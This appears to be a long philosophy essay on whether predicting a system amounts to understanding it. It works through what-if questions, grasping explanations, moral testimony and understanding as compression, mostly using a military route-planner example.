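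The probability of a storm given a low barometer reading can differ greatly from the probability given that somebody sets the needle to low. Imagine 100 days, on 20 of which the pressure falls and the barometer reads low. Storms come on 16 of those 20 days and on four of the other 80, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is 80 percent. If somebody had jammed the needle at low for all 100 days, the same 20 storms would have come, so the probability of a storm given that somebody sets the needle to low is 20 percent.

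We cannot work out from weather records alone how likely a storm would be if we set a barometer's needle to low. The records could look the same if needles controlled the weather, and setting the needle to low would then make a storm 80 percent likely. We know that needles don't control the weather because we know something about barometers that we would not have learned by watching them for another thousand days.

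The second and third levels are easier to confuse. Suppose the southern road adds an hour to a journey and the northern road adds nothing. A convoy took the northern road today and arrived two hours late. If we ask what happens to convoys that go south, they usually arrive an hour late. But if we ask what would have happened to *this* convoy had it gone south, we have to use what we know about it. Pearl's method has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. We first infer from the late arrival that something other than the road delayed the convoy by two hours, and the drivers tell us it was a worn tyre. We then change the route to south and leave the tyre as it was. Finally, we work out when the convoy would have arrived, which is three hours late if the tyre would have failed on either road.

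### Two officers and a route planner

Suppose a software planner always recommends whichever of two routes uses less fuel, including any detour to refuel. Officer A has watched it handle 200 cases and predicts that it will recommend the north route when the bridge is open and the south route otherwise. This rule matches the planner's recommendation in 190 of the 200 cases. Officer B, who knows that the planner minimises fuel, works out how much each route would use and matches all 200.

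Then the army moves its fuel depots. The bridge stays open, but the southern route now uses less fuel. The planner recommends south in all of the next 20 cases. A predicts north every time and gets none right, while B gets all 20 right.

A's rule has stopped working altogether, but if we pool the 220 cases, A is still right 86 percent of the time and seems only a little less reliable than before. Officer C, by contrast, knows the fuel rule but is careless with arithmetic, and makes mistakes at about the same rate whatever the depots are doing.

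| | Familiar cases (200) | Changed cases (20) | Pooled (220) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 190 (95%) | 0 (0%) | 190 (86%) |
| Officer B | 200 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 220 (100%) |
| Officer C | 173 (86.5%) | 17 (85%) | 190 (86%) |

A and C have the same pooled score, but we would want A's advice before the depots move and C's after. The pooled score also depends on how many changed cases the sample includes. With five changed cases instead of 20, A would have scored 93 percent without knowing any more about the planner.

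A's rule is better than a barometer reading in one respect. The bridge does affect the recommendation, because closing it forces convoys on the northern route into a long detour that burns fuel. So A can correctly answer "What would the planner recommend if the bridge closed?" In Woodward's terms, A has found a relationship that is invariant under changes to the bridge but not under changes to the depots, much as Hooke's law holds for small stretches but not large ones. A therefore seems to understand the planner a little.

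The example also shows why what-if questions are so useful to an examiner. In the familiar cases A and B disagree only ten times in 200, so an examiner who picked familiar cases at random would typically go through about 20 before the two gave different answers. Asking what the planner would recommend if the depots moved south separates them at once, and the examiner can ask this before anybody has moved a depot. (A's ten mistakes were a clue that the bridge was not the whole story, but a score of 95 percent gives people little reason to look into their mistakes.)

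### Measuring understanding by what-if answers

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose measuring understanding by the answers people can give to what-if questions. People understand the aspects of a phenomenon about which they can draw correct what-if conclusions, and the more of these they can draw, and the more precisely, the more they understand. They think understanding is the ability to reach these answers, not an inner state for which the answers are evidence. After all, teachers do not look into a student's mind, and psychologists judge whether somebody has the right mental model by what the person can do with it.

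People often need tools to answer what-if questions, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count what people can do with those tools as part of their understanding. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling put two kinds of household on a checkerboard with some empty squares, and let households move if they disliked the mix of their neighbours. If every household wants to be in the majority, the board will obviously end up segregated. It is nearly impossible to work out in one's head what happens if households only want to avoid being in a small minority, such as less than a third of their neighbourhood, because every move changes the neighbourhood for other households. With a board or a computer, we can find out that segregation usually follows anyway. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that in such cases the understanding belongs to the modeller and the model together.

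Understanding a model is different from understanding the world with it. Somebody who has used Schelling's checkerboard model for years may know exactly what happens if the neighbourhoods get larger or the households get fussier, but may still not know why Chicago is segregated, because the model leaves out differences in income and discrimination by estate agents. Even if the model's mechanism does operate in Chicago, we can conclude only that mild preferences for similar neighbours could produce segregation, not how much or how quickly.

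A person might also give correct what-if answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose Officer D believes the planner minimises distance rather than fuel. On flat ground the shortest route nearly always uses the least fuel, so D does as well as B even after the depots move. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would reply that D's theory must then be partly right, because it captures how the recommendation depends on the position of the depots. They accept that a completely mistaken model could in principle give reliable what-if answers by accident, but they know of no such case. D's theory supports their reply, because it goes wrong only where the shortest route does not use the least fuel. We could expose that error by asking what the planner would recommend if the shorter road ran over a mountain.

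The harder problem is how to count correct answers. B can tell us what the planner would recommend if the southern route used one litre less than the northern one, or two, or three. B can give as many correct answers of this kind as we like, all from the same piece of knowledge.

Counting what-if questions also seems to favour detail for its own sake. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that early versions of Woodward's theory can show why a biologist's or a psychologist's explanation is ever better than a physicist's, since the physicist can answer more what-if questions. Someone who knew every voltage in the planner's processor could say what would happen if a single transistor failed. B cannot, but B's explanation, "it minimises fuel", is still the better one for anyone who has to move a convoy.

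Kuorikoski and Ylikoski offer a partial answer: some gains in understanding are worth more than others, and we should care most about questions that matter in theory or in practice. They also value explanations that make it easy to draw conclusions, and a list of voltages does not make this easy. This seems sensible, but the measure is then not just a count, because somebody has to decide which questions matter. Two examiners with different purposes could rank the same two officers differently.

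### From a proposal to a test

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) design a test of this kind for people and AI systems. It would contain three types of question. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of an electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, often with a contrast, such as why patient A got better with a treatment and patient B did not. What-if questions ask what would happen if something changed, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight bouncing on it.

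A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* takes a time of 2π√(*m*/*k*) to complete each bounce. A student who knows this formula can work out that a spring four times as stiff would halve the time. Barman and colleagues would also ask what happens if the spring breaks. To answer, the student has to realise that the formula no longer applies. The researchers think answering what-if questions well requires both a good explanation and knowledge of its limits.

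Barman and colleagues use the other two types of question as well as what-if questions because somebody may be able to explain why a thing happened without being able to say what would have happened otherwise. They think this person may have a less sophisticated understanding, which a test made up only of what-if questions would score as zero.

They report no results, because the test does not exist yet. They want experts in each field to write the questions, give them different weights and keep the answers off the internet. This last precaution matters because people and AI systems can memorise the answer to a what-if question just as they can memorise the charge of an electron. Barman and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a teacher, human or machine, has passed on any understanding. The student takes one test before the lesson and another afterwards, on the same material but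 with different questions. Henk de Regt, one of the paper's authors, was still exploring how to measure understanding in people and AI systems on a common scale in November 2025, according to Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

Which what-if questions we should ask about a machine depends on what somebody wants to do with it. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, define technological understanding as the ability to achieve an aim by using a device. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it and be helpless when it breaks down. De Jong and De Haro distinguish people who operate a device, people who design it and people who think up uses for it, and give each group its own what-if questions. Adapted to the route planner, these ask about changes to three different things:

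- *The input.* A driver needs to know how rain would affect the brakes. An officer who uses the planner needs to know what it would recommend if the depots moved or the bridge closed.
- *The internals.* The designer of a measuring machine needs to know what would happen if a blue laser replaced the red one. The planner's programmer needs to know how the recommendations would change if it counted hours on the road as well as litres of fuel.
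- *The purpose.* Somebody looking for new uses for a device needs to know whether it would suit a different aim. If the commander wanted to surprise the enemy instead of saving fuel, would the planner be any use?

Officer B can answer the questions about inputs and, given the new formula, some of the questions about internals. B cannot learn much about surprise from the fuel rule alone, because surprise depends on what the enemy is watching. De Jong and De Haro wrote their account for physical devices and say that extending it to software would take more work. One difficulty may be that some software learns from the cases it handles, so its inputs change its internals over time.

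### Is a what-if answer just another prediction?

A sceptic could say that B has only made 20 more correct predictions. Barman and colleagues themselves say that we can think of an answer to a what-would-happen-if question as "a prediction that involves some sort of manipulation or intervention on a system". If that is right, B has the same kind of knowledge as A but predicts correctly over a wider range of cases, and understanding a system just means predicting it over a wide enough range.

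The sceptic is largely right about what-if questions that change the input. We scored B's answers about the depots the same way as A's, by comparing them with the planner's recommendations. Anyone who could predict the planner's recommendation for every possible arrangement of depots, roads and bridges could answer every such question.

The sceptic has still conceded a lot, because nobody's ordinary record of predictions covers all those arrangements, and a longer record of the same kind might not help. The 100 days of weather fitted both a world in which barometer needles control storms and one in which they do not. To tell the two apart, we have to see an intervention or know something about how barometers work.

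Changes to the internals are harder for the sceptic to account for. Output prediction is about the planner as it stands, but asking what it would recommend if it counted hours is about a different planner, which may never exist. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same change. Suppose one calculates the fuel for each route, while the other looks up the recommendation in a stored table. If a programmer corrects the figure for a truck's fuel consumption, the first program may change its recommendations, but the second will not. The sceptic could count every modified program as one more case to predict, but a good predictor would then have to know how the parts of the program produce its output, and the sceptic would have given up the claim that predicting outputs is enough.

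The output may stay the same when the purpose changes. The planner will still recommend the route that uses less fuel even if the commander now wants surprise. We cannot find out whether that recommendation is still worth following by predicting it. We might have to predict whether the enemy would notice a convoy on the southern road, and whether the route is worth taking also depends on what the commander is willing to risk.

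We often cannot check the answers to what-if questions about the past. With the planner we usually can, by loading yesterday's data, moving the depots on the map and running the program again. But we cannot send yesterday's convoy down the other road, so an examiner who asks what would have happened to it has to mark the answer using other evidence, such as what happened to similar convoys and what the drivers know about the tyre.

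The sceptic's claim is plausible for changes to the input and much weaker for the other two kinds of change. It is a separate question whether someone who could predict every output would still lack some understanding, since no real predictor comes close to doing that.

### What-if questions about chaotic systems

Some what-if questions have no usable answer, even for someone who knows the system's rules. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulations of two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, and of logistic growth, in which a population grows and then levels off.

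Aalaila and colleagues simulated each system with random disturbances, recorded noisy measurements of it, and used these measurements to estimate what had actually happened. They then used Pearl's three steps to ask what would have happened from a different starting point: they inferred the disturbances, changed the starting point and ran the system forward. In the chaotic systems, they changed one starting coordinate by only 0.0001.

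In the Lorenz system, the what-if answers went badly wrong after about 500 time steps, even though Aalaila and colleagues used the true equations and parameters. With estimated parameters, this happened after about 300 steps, and with parameters drawn from a range of plausible values, after about ten. Estimates of what had actually happened stayed accurate. In the logistic system, the what-if answers stayed fairly close to the correct ones, although the starting population had doubled from 10 to 20.

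Aalaila and colleagues judged the what-if answers against a run with no random disturbances, so part of the gap comes from the disturbances rather than from errors in the reasoning. Still, we would expect this result from chaos, and it means that an accurate account of what a system did does not guarantee accurate answers about what it would have done.

Some what-if questions about a chaotic system can still be answered. Under the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), nobody can work out the fortieth number from a measured starting number. But someone who understands the rule can easily say what would happen if the 4 were a 2. Starting from 0.1, the numbers would run 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486 and 0.4996. They would settle at one half from any start between 0 and 1.

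A test that rewarded only precise answers would therefore give everyone a low score on a chaotic system, including anyone who could explain why precise answers are impossible. "Nobody could know that" should sometimes get full marks. Deciding when is difficult because, as Aalaila and colleagues point out, it is very hard to tell whether a real system is chaotic or merely complicated. Officer B can work out what the planner would have recommended if the depots had moved a day earlier, but may be unable to tell whether the question of how the battle would then have gone has a usable answer.

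## What is it to grasp why something happens?

Suppose somebody correctly tells Officer A that the route planner has switched to the southern route because that route now uses less fuel, and A believes it. A then has a true belief of the form "*p* because *q*", where *p* is the planner's recommendation and *q* is the reason for it. Many philosophers think a person can have such a belief without understanding why *p*. They say the person must also grasp the explanation, but they disagree about what grasping is.

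Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives the example of a 1991 Volkswagen whose gauges have all stopped working. A mechanic tells the owner that the cause is a bad ignition switch. The owner has an excellent reason to believe this, but no idea how a switch could stop a speedometer. Being told more may not help, since a student can accept on a teacher's word that a proof explains a theorem, that the key to the proof is that one number is divisible by another, and that every further step is correct, without seeing why the theorem is true. Grimm concludes that accepting such claims, however many, is not enough to grasp why something is so.

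### Grasping as an ability

Grimm's own account, in *Understanding and Transparency* (2015), starts with an imagined customer in a coffee shop who nudges a table with her knee and spills her cup. We could draw a map of this with points for the knee, the music, the time of day, the colour of the cup and the spill. Only the knee gets an arrow to the spill. Each point stands for something that could have been different. For example, the knee might have stayed still, or the shop might have played another song.

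Grimm thinks that accepting this map as accurate because an expert vouched for it would not be understanding. To understand the spill, we have to be able to anticipate how changing the value at one point would affect the others. For example, we would need to see that the cup stays upright without the nudge but still spills if a different song is playing. A map of how the US House of Representatives works would need far more arrows, but Grimm sees this as only a difference of degree. Grimm therefore rejects the usual division between understanding why something happened and understanding a whole subject.

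In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm compares grasping a cause with doing arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293. If an expert tells them that the answer *must* be 293, they know that too, but they still don't see why it couldn't be anything else. Someone who works through the sum does. Similarly, someone who grasps a cause sees how the effect would change if the cause did.

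On this account, whether the aide from the river crossing understands the ranking depends partly on facts the aide doesn't know. The aide's map has one arrow, from the length of the march to the ranking. If length affects the ranking, the aide understands the ranking a little. If tree cover affects it instead, the arrow is wrong and the aide doesn't understand the ranking at all.

Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, describes grasping as "cognitive control" over the relation between a reason and what it explains. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, lists the six abilities this involves. Somebody who understands why the planner recommended the southern route can, in the right circumstances:

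- follow another person's explanation of the recommendation;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the fuel figures that the planner will recommend south;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as one with a third route;
- give the right reason when told only that the planner recommended south;
- give the right reason for a similar recommendation, such as north for a different convoy.

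Hills describes someone who lacks this control. They have read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat. They know all three things but may be unable to connect them, and might not realise that the cat next door must also be a mammal.

Only two of the six abilities are abilities to predict. The other four involve following or giving explanations, and two of those require working back from an outcome to the reason for it. The aide can predict first place in the ranking from a short march, but can't give the right reason for it. So on Hills's account the aide does not understand the ranking, even if march length does affect it.

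De Regt's test, which Chirimuuta applied to brain models, is whether scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. De Regt and Dennis Dieks illustrate this with the theory that a gas consists of molecules in constant motion, whose collisions with the walls of a container produce pressure. We can tell without calculating that heating the gas in a sealed container must raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. We can also tell that letting the gas expand lowers the pressure, because each part of the wall takes fewer hits.

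The aide also reaches an answer without calculating, but relies on experience of which plan tends to win rather than a theory of how the software works. The programmer who wrote the ranking code can see immediately that higher fuel prices will count against plans with longer marches, which is much closer to what de Regt has in mind.

### Grasping a correct explanation

The philosopher of science Michael Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Understanding a theory requires only the ability to construct, or at least grasp, the explanations the theory would offer. A historian can therefore understand the eighteenth-century theory that burning wood gives off a substance called phlogiston, and could use it to explain why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can absorb no more phlogiston).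 But nobody can use the theory to understand why the candle really goes out, because phlogiston does not exist.

By the same standard, an officer who has worked out an elaborate but mistaken theory of the ranking software understands the theory but not the rankings. The aide, who has no explanation, doesn't understand them either.

A person can have a correct explanation without fully grasping it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it. Suppose an engineer tells a new lieutenant that plan B came first because its route runs through dead ground, meaning ground the enemy can't see from their position. The lieutenant can repeat this and even define the term. But if the lieutenant can't pick out dead ground on a map or from a hilltop, they have only a weak grasp of the explanation on Strevens's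 account.

This is a different skill from the one Grimm describes. The lieutenant may be able to say that the plan would have ranked lower if the route had not run through dead ground, but they can't tell whether a given route does.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher of science, thinks talk of grasping makes understanding sound more mysterious than it is. In Khalifa's view, to understand why something happened is to know explanations of it, and the abilities this takes are "especially unspecial", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A fire investigator might consider faulty wiring, lightning and a stray cigarette, look for evidence of each, and find that only the wiring fits. The investigator then understands why the house burned down, and has used only the ordinary reasoning that scientists use to test any hypothesis.

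Khalifa puts understanding on a scale that runs from a minimum, through everyday understanding and that of a typical scientist, to an ideal. Anyone who correctly believes that *q* explains *p* has at least the minimum. So Officer A, who has heard about the fuel, understands the planner's recommendation at least minimally, but the aide, who has no belief about what explains it, does not.

In *Understanding: not know-how*, Emily Sullivan (2017) defends a similar view against the argument that understanding must be more than knowledge because it involves abilities. She imagines a man whose house has burned down because old nine-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. When the fire marshal explains this, the man remembers the jolt he felt as a boy from touching his tongue to such a battery, and he sees that tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire. He then tells his young daughter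 that the house burned down "because old batteries caught fire". The daughter has no idea how they could have, because there were batteries all over the house and none had ever caught fire before. She knows the cause but can't explain the fire or say how anyone could have prevented it.

Many philosophers conclude that the father has a kind of know-how that his daughter lacks. Sullivan replies that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if the driver would also have got the colour right had it been green. A passenger who guesses "red" with closed eyes may be correct, but doesn't know that the light is red. So the driver's knowledge depends on an ability to respond to changing conditions, but it is still knowledge of a fact. Sullivan thinks understanding involves abilities of this sort, which are quite unlike a potter's ability to make a vase.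 If so, we can't conclude that understanding is more than knowledge just because it takes ability.

Xingming Hu goes further and argues that knowing a cause already requires being able to answer some what-if questions. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu thinks she doesn't even know that the push moved the car.

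Morita answers that Sullivan and Hu mix up the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities they gain by understanding. Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule's pyramid shape makes it polar, meaning that one side has a slight positive charge and the other a slight negative one. She has good reasons to trust the book, and finding them took some judgement, so she knows why ammonia is polar. But when she reads that the water molecule is bent, she may be unable to work out that water is polar too. If she can, Morita says, she also understands why ammonia is polar. The child with the toy car must have the concept of a cause before she can know any cause, and anyone with that concept can answer the simplest what-if question.

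Morita seems right that Alice could trust the textbook wisely and still be stuck on water. But this may show only that she needs to know more. In both molecules the central atom draws electrons away from the hydrogen atoms, and the shape keeps these pulls from cancelling out. If she knew this, she could probably work out water. Paulina Sliwa likewise says that a parent understands a house fire better than a child does because the parent knows more about why the house burned down. Amber Riaz describes full understanding as a "hyper-knowledge" that includes knowing why things turn out differently in slightly different situations.

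By this point the two sides differ little in practice. Both would test whether Alice understands by asking her about a molecule she has not read about. They disagree about whether a correct answer would show an ability or just more knowledge.

### Right by luck

A person can also arrive at the right explanation by accident. Grimm describes a blacksmith who heats an anvil so that chestnuts burst on it, and lightly taps each one with a hammer just as it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself breaks the chestnut. Becky walks in at that moment and concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have been wrong, and Grimm thinks she does not understand why the chestnut broke.

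Kvanvig's opposing example is a reader who picks up the one accurate book about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains, when all the other books within reach are full of errors. Kvanvig says this reader doesn't know why the Comanche dominated, because the reader could so easily have picked a different book, but does understand why, because understanding depends on how the reader fits true information together. Grimm thinks the reader can both know and understand why if the book's author did proper research, but can do neither if the author made everything up and happened to be right. Pritchard and Hills take a position in between, allowing that we can gain understanding from a source we were lucky to choose, but Pritchard denies that we can gain it from a lie that turns out to be true.

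If the aide guesses correctly that the software penalises exposure to drones, these philosophers would probably all deny that the guess is understanding. Even Kvanvig requires that an explanation fit the evidence a person has, and the aide's evidence supports the drone explanation no better than one based on fuel.

### Can we understand something we cannot explain?

People with long experience often predict well but can't say how. The standard example is the chicken sexer, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but may be unable to say which features distinguish them. Most philosophers accept that the chicken sexer knows which chicks are male. They disagree more about whether anyone could *understand* something without being able to put it into words.

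In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), the epistemologist Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as comprehending structures, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a web of causes. On her view, a person who understands a structure sees how its parts fit together and is directly aware of seeing it. A person can perhaps know something without knowing that they know it, but "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

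Grimm objects with the case of a broken refrigerator. We find the light off and the food warm, then notice that the refrigerator is unplugged, and feel we understand. But perhaps a short circuit had already broken it, and somebody unplugged it for fear of a fire. We couldn't tell which of these had happened by examining our own minds. This reply seems convincing for any understanding of the physical world, although Grimm allows that Zagzebski may be right about the understanding of concepts.

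Pritchard defends a weaker requirement. People may be wrong about whether they understand, but if they do, they must be able to give some grounds for it. Grimm thinks even this is too strict, because it would exclude young children and animals. Susan Carey and colleagues found that infants of seven to ten months looked longer when a beanbag flew out from behind a screen and the screen then dropped to reveal nobody there. The infants seem to have inferred that somebody threw it. Alison Gopnik showed children of two and three a machine that played music when they put certain blocks on it, and they worked out which ones.

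The infants' surprise is fairly weak evidence, since a baby who had only learned that people tend to be near flying beanbags would also be surprised. Grimm's example of rats is stronger evidence. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food. When they caused the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked less. They seem to have treated a tone they caused like a barometer needle moved by hand, which is no sign of the weather, though psychologists still debate whether there is a simpler explanation.

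Some philosophers would deny that this is real understanding. Thomas Hurka says that a dog may know that a ball is falling but cannot understand why, because it cannot connect the fall to general truths about falling bodies. Grimm replies that laws help us understand only because they contain information about what depends on what. Newton's *F* = *ma* describes how the force on an object, its mass and its acceleration vary together. A toddler who has learned that pushing a stand makes the toy on top fall off has learned a crude relation of the same kind. Others say that understanding requires knowing the mechanism, and Grimm gives the same answer as with the chopped onions.

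We could also distinguish basic understanding, which animals may have, from a reflective kind that people can put into words. Grimm does not object to this, but points out that only the reflective kind would then involve the ability to explain.

Adults sometimes understand things without words too. The philosopher Peter Lipton said he had never properly understood why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. He thought a person could understand the motion from such a display and still be unable to give the explanation. Strevens might reply that this person has grasped the explanation without words.

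If Grimm is right, an operator who can't explain a machine may still understand it. Such an operator, if they also predicted well in changed cases, would understand something useful but would have trouble sharing it.

### Can one person give another understanding?

We can learn that the next train arrives at 4:15 just because a stranger on the platform tells us. But Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, wrote in 1980 that "understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is." A teacher may explain clearly how type 2 diabetes works, and the students may believe every word and still not see how the facts fit together.

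The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why one person might not be able to give another understanding just by telling them something. Zagzebski holds that each person has to see or grasp it first-hand. Hills holds that understanding is an ability, and people can't usually pass on abilities by talking. For example, a pianist can tell us which keys to press, but that won't make us able to play the piece.

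In Grimm's counterexample, someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and their colleague immediately understands why they are late. Kenneth Boyd also thinks that understanding can pass from speaker to hearer much as knowledge does, if the hearer has the right concepts. Boyd doesn't accept that the need to grasp things first-hand rules this out, since we also have to believe things for ourselves and still get a great deal of knowledge from what other people tell us.

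Sullivan's fire example fits this well. The marshal's explanation worked for the father, who already knew a little about batteries and electricity, but the father's shorter version failed with his daughter. Sliwa would say that the daughter still understands why the house burned down, though not very well.

Grimm says something similar about Pritchard's version of the story, in which a fire chief tells a small boy that faulty wiring burned down his house. The boy might simply accept this and be ready to repeat it to his friends. But if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wires been sound, he has some understanding, though less than the chief. Grimm even wonders whether the boy could truly believe the chief without seeing this much. If the boy attached no meaning to "because", he would be parroting the sentence, or believing only that whatever the chief said is true.

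Burnyeat seems to be right that being told an explanation does not guarantee understanding, but sometimes it is enough, as with the one-word explanation "traffic". The same must be true of a commander who relies on a briefing. "It minimises fuel" will help anyone who knows how far the convoy has to go and where the depots are. "It gave more weight to the seventh variable" may be just as accurate but not help the listener understand.

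### Deferring about right and wrong

Relying on other people's word seems odder in moral matters. Few people mind trusting a stranger about a train, but many would be uneasy about someone who believed eating meat was wrong only because a friend said so.

In Hills's example, eating meat is wrong because of how much animals suffer on modern farms, and someone believes both the conclusion and the reason on the word of a reliable authority. This person may be unable to say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions. Hills says they know that eating meat is wrong, and know the reason, but do not understand why it is wrong.

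Philosophers give several reasons why this should matter. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, mentions Kant's demand that we act *because* of our duty, not merely in line with it. A person who acts because a friend said so may fall short of this. Sarah McGrath and Hills argue that such an action lacks moral worth. Hills also thinks virtuous people are authorities on what is right, and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of such a person as "her own moral compass". Laura Callahan adds that moral understanding includes emotional responses, which are hard to acquire from testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, also considers whether there is any moral knowledge to pass on, and whether relying on others damages a person's character.

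The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that moral testimony gives us at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. It also doesn't follow that we would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. This seems right, because somebody who ignores a wise friend and then reasons badly has neither knowledge nor understanding. Taking the advice would at least have kept them from doing wrong, and they could still have gone on thinking about the reasons.

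In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's account of moral understanding. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's focus on giving and following explanations is too narrow because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. For example, somebody who has lost a parent may know exactly what to say to a grieving friend without being able to explain it any better than anyone else. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out that most recent writers assume that moral understanding is understanding why something is right or wrong, without discussing whether this is correct.

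Moral understanding also differs from predicting what a moral authority will say. A person might learn to predict a wise friend's verdicts very accurately and still, like the aide, have no way to tell whether the next verdict was a mistake.

### What each account requires

The aide can predict the ranking but has no explanation of it, while the battery owner's daughter has a correct explanation of the fire but couldn't say which other batteries are dangerous. None of these philosophers has discussed the aide, so the verdicts below about that case are inferences from their accounts, as are most of those about the daughter.

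| | What understanding requires | Does the aide understand the ranking? | Does the daughter understand the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm | Anticipating how a change in one thing would change another, and having learned this in a reliable way | A little, if march length really affects the ranking | A little, if she sees that without the batteries there would have been no fire |
| Hills | Following and giving the explanation, and extending it to similar cases | No | No |
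| De Regt | Seeing what follows from a theory without exact calculation | No, because the aide has no theory of the software | No, because she has no theory of how batteries work |
| Strevens | Grasping a correct explanation, including recognising the things it mentions | No | Only as far as she grasps the explanation |
| Khalifa | Knowing a correct explanation, with better understanding as knowledge grows | No | Yes, at the lowest level |
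| Zagzebski | Seeing how the parts fit together, and being aware of seeing it | No | No, unless she comes to see the connection herself |

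## Would someone who predicted every output understand the system?

Someone who thinks prediction amounts to understanding can dismiss the aide as a mediocre predictor. That objection would not apply to a person who correctly predicted the output for every input. If this person could still fail to understand the system, then even perfect prediction is not sufficient for understanding.

### A complete table

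Suppose a simple route planner receives 20 yes-or-no reports, each on whether some condition favours the southern route, such as a closed bridge in the north or a full fuel depot in the south. The planner is *deterministic*, meaning the same reports always lead to the same recommendation. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of reports, and a clerk has written down the planner's recommendation for each.

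With this table, the clerk can answer every what-if question about the planner's inputs. To find out what the planner would have recommended yesterday with the bridge open, the clerk changes one report and looks up the new row. The clerk can even measure how much the bridge matters. The rows form 524,288 pairs that differ only in the report about the bridge, and the recommendation changes in 92,378 of those pairs, or about 18 percent. Each comparison changes one input and holds the others fixed, as Woodward's interventions do. (If the planner used chance, the table would have to list probabilities, but the argument would be much the same.)

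The planner recommends south if at least 11 of the 20 reports favour it, a rule that fits on one line. The clerk may not know this rule. Reading the table at one row a second would take 12 days, and few people would spot the rule while reading. With 40 reports, the rule would still fit on one line, but reading the table would take about 35,000 years.

Anyone who knows the rule can see that all the reports count equally, and that the bridge matters only when exactly ten of the other 19 reports favour south. The clerk could work this out too, with a computer and some time. So the clerk already has all the information about how the inputs affect the recommendation, but not in a form that anyone could keep in mind.

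Some tables have no such rule behind them. The clerk's table has 1,048,576 entries with two possible values each, so it takes up that many bits. Fewer than one in a thousand possible tables of this size can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there aren't enough short descriptions for the rest. If the planner's table couldn't be shortened by more than ten bits, there would be hardly any pattern for the clerk to miss.

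### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding consists of having something like the one-line rule. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Which information is useful depends on the setting. In a logic exam, for example, a list of the fonts in the textbook is not useful.

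Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he could not have continued. An experienced logician instead remembers the general strategy and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest. The clerk is like the student, because if a page of the clerk's table went missing, the clerk could not fill it in. Someone can still understand what they have memorised. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and also understands multiplication, because he could rebuild the table by adding.

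To measure how short a description is, Wilkenfeld borrows a method from statistics and computer science called *minimum description length*. We add the length of a hypothesis *H* to the length of the data *D* once we describe them with the help of *H*:

total length = *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

For the planner, *H* is the one-line rule, and the second term is zero because the rule has no exceptions. If the planner broke the rule in ten rows, we would need 20 bits to pick out each one, or 200 bits in all, which is still far shorter than the table.

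A short rule can also fit by accident. "The shortest march comes first" is a brief summary of the aide's 200 exercises, but it may fit them only because the shortest road always had tree cover. Wilkenfeld faces a similar problem with 22 points on a graph. An overfitted curve summarises them more briefly than a simple curve with a list of its errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the overfitted curve gives more understanding of only those 22 points, while the simple curve gives more understanding of how they fit into the wider world.

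This would mean that the aide understands the 200 rankings but not the software. That is hard to accept if march length did not affect any of the rankings. The aide would then have a useful summary of which plans came first but a false idea of why.

The clerk's complete table lists every input, so no new input can expose an accidental rule. But a rule that fits every row may still not be the one the planner follows. "Recommend north if at least ten reports fail to favour south" gives the same answer in all 1,048,576 cases. The planner might count either kind of report, and the two rules are about equally short, so length gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

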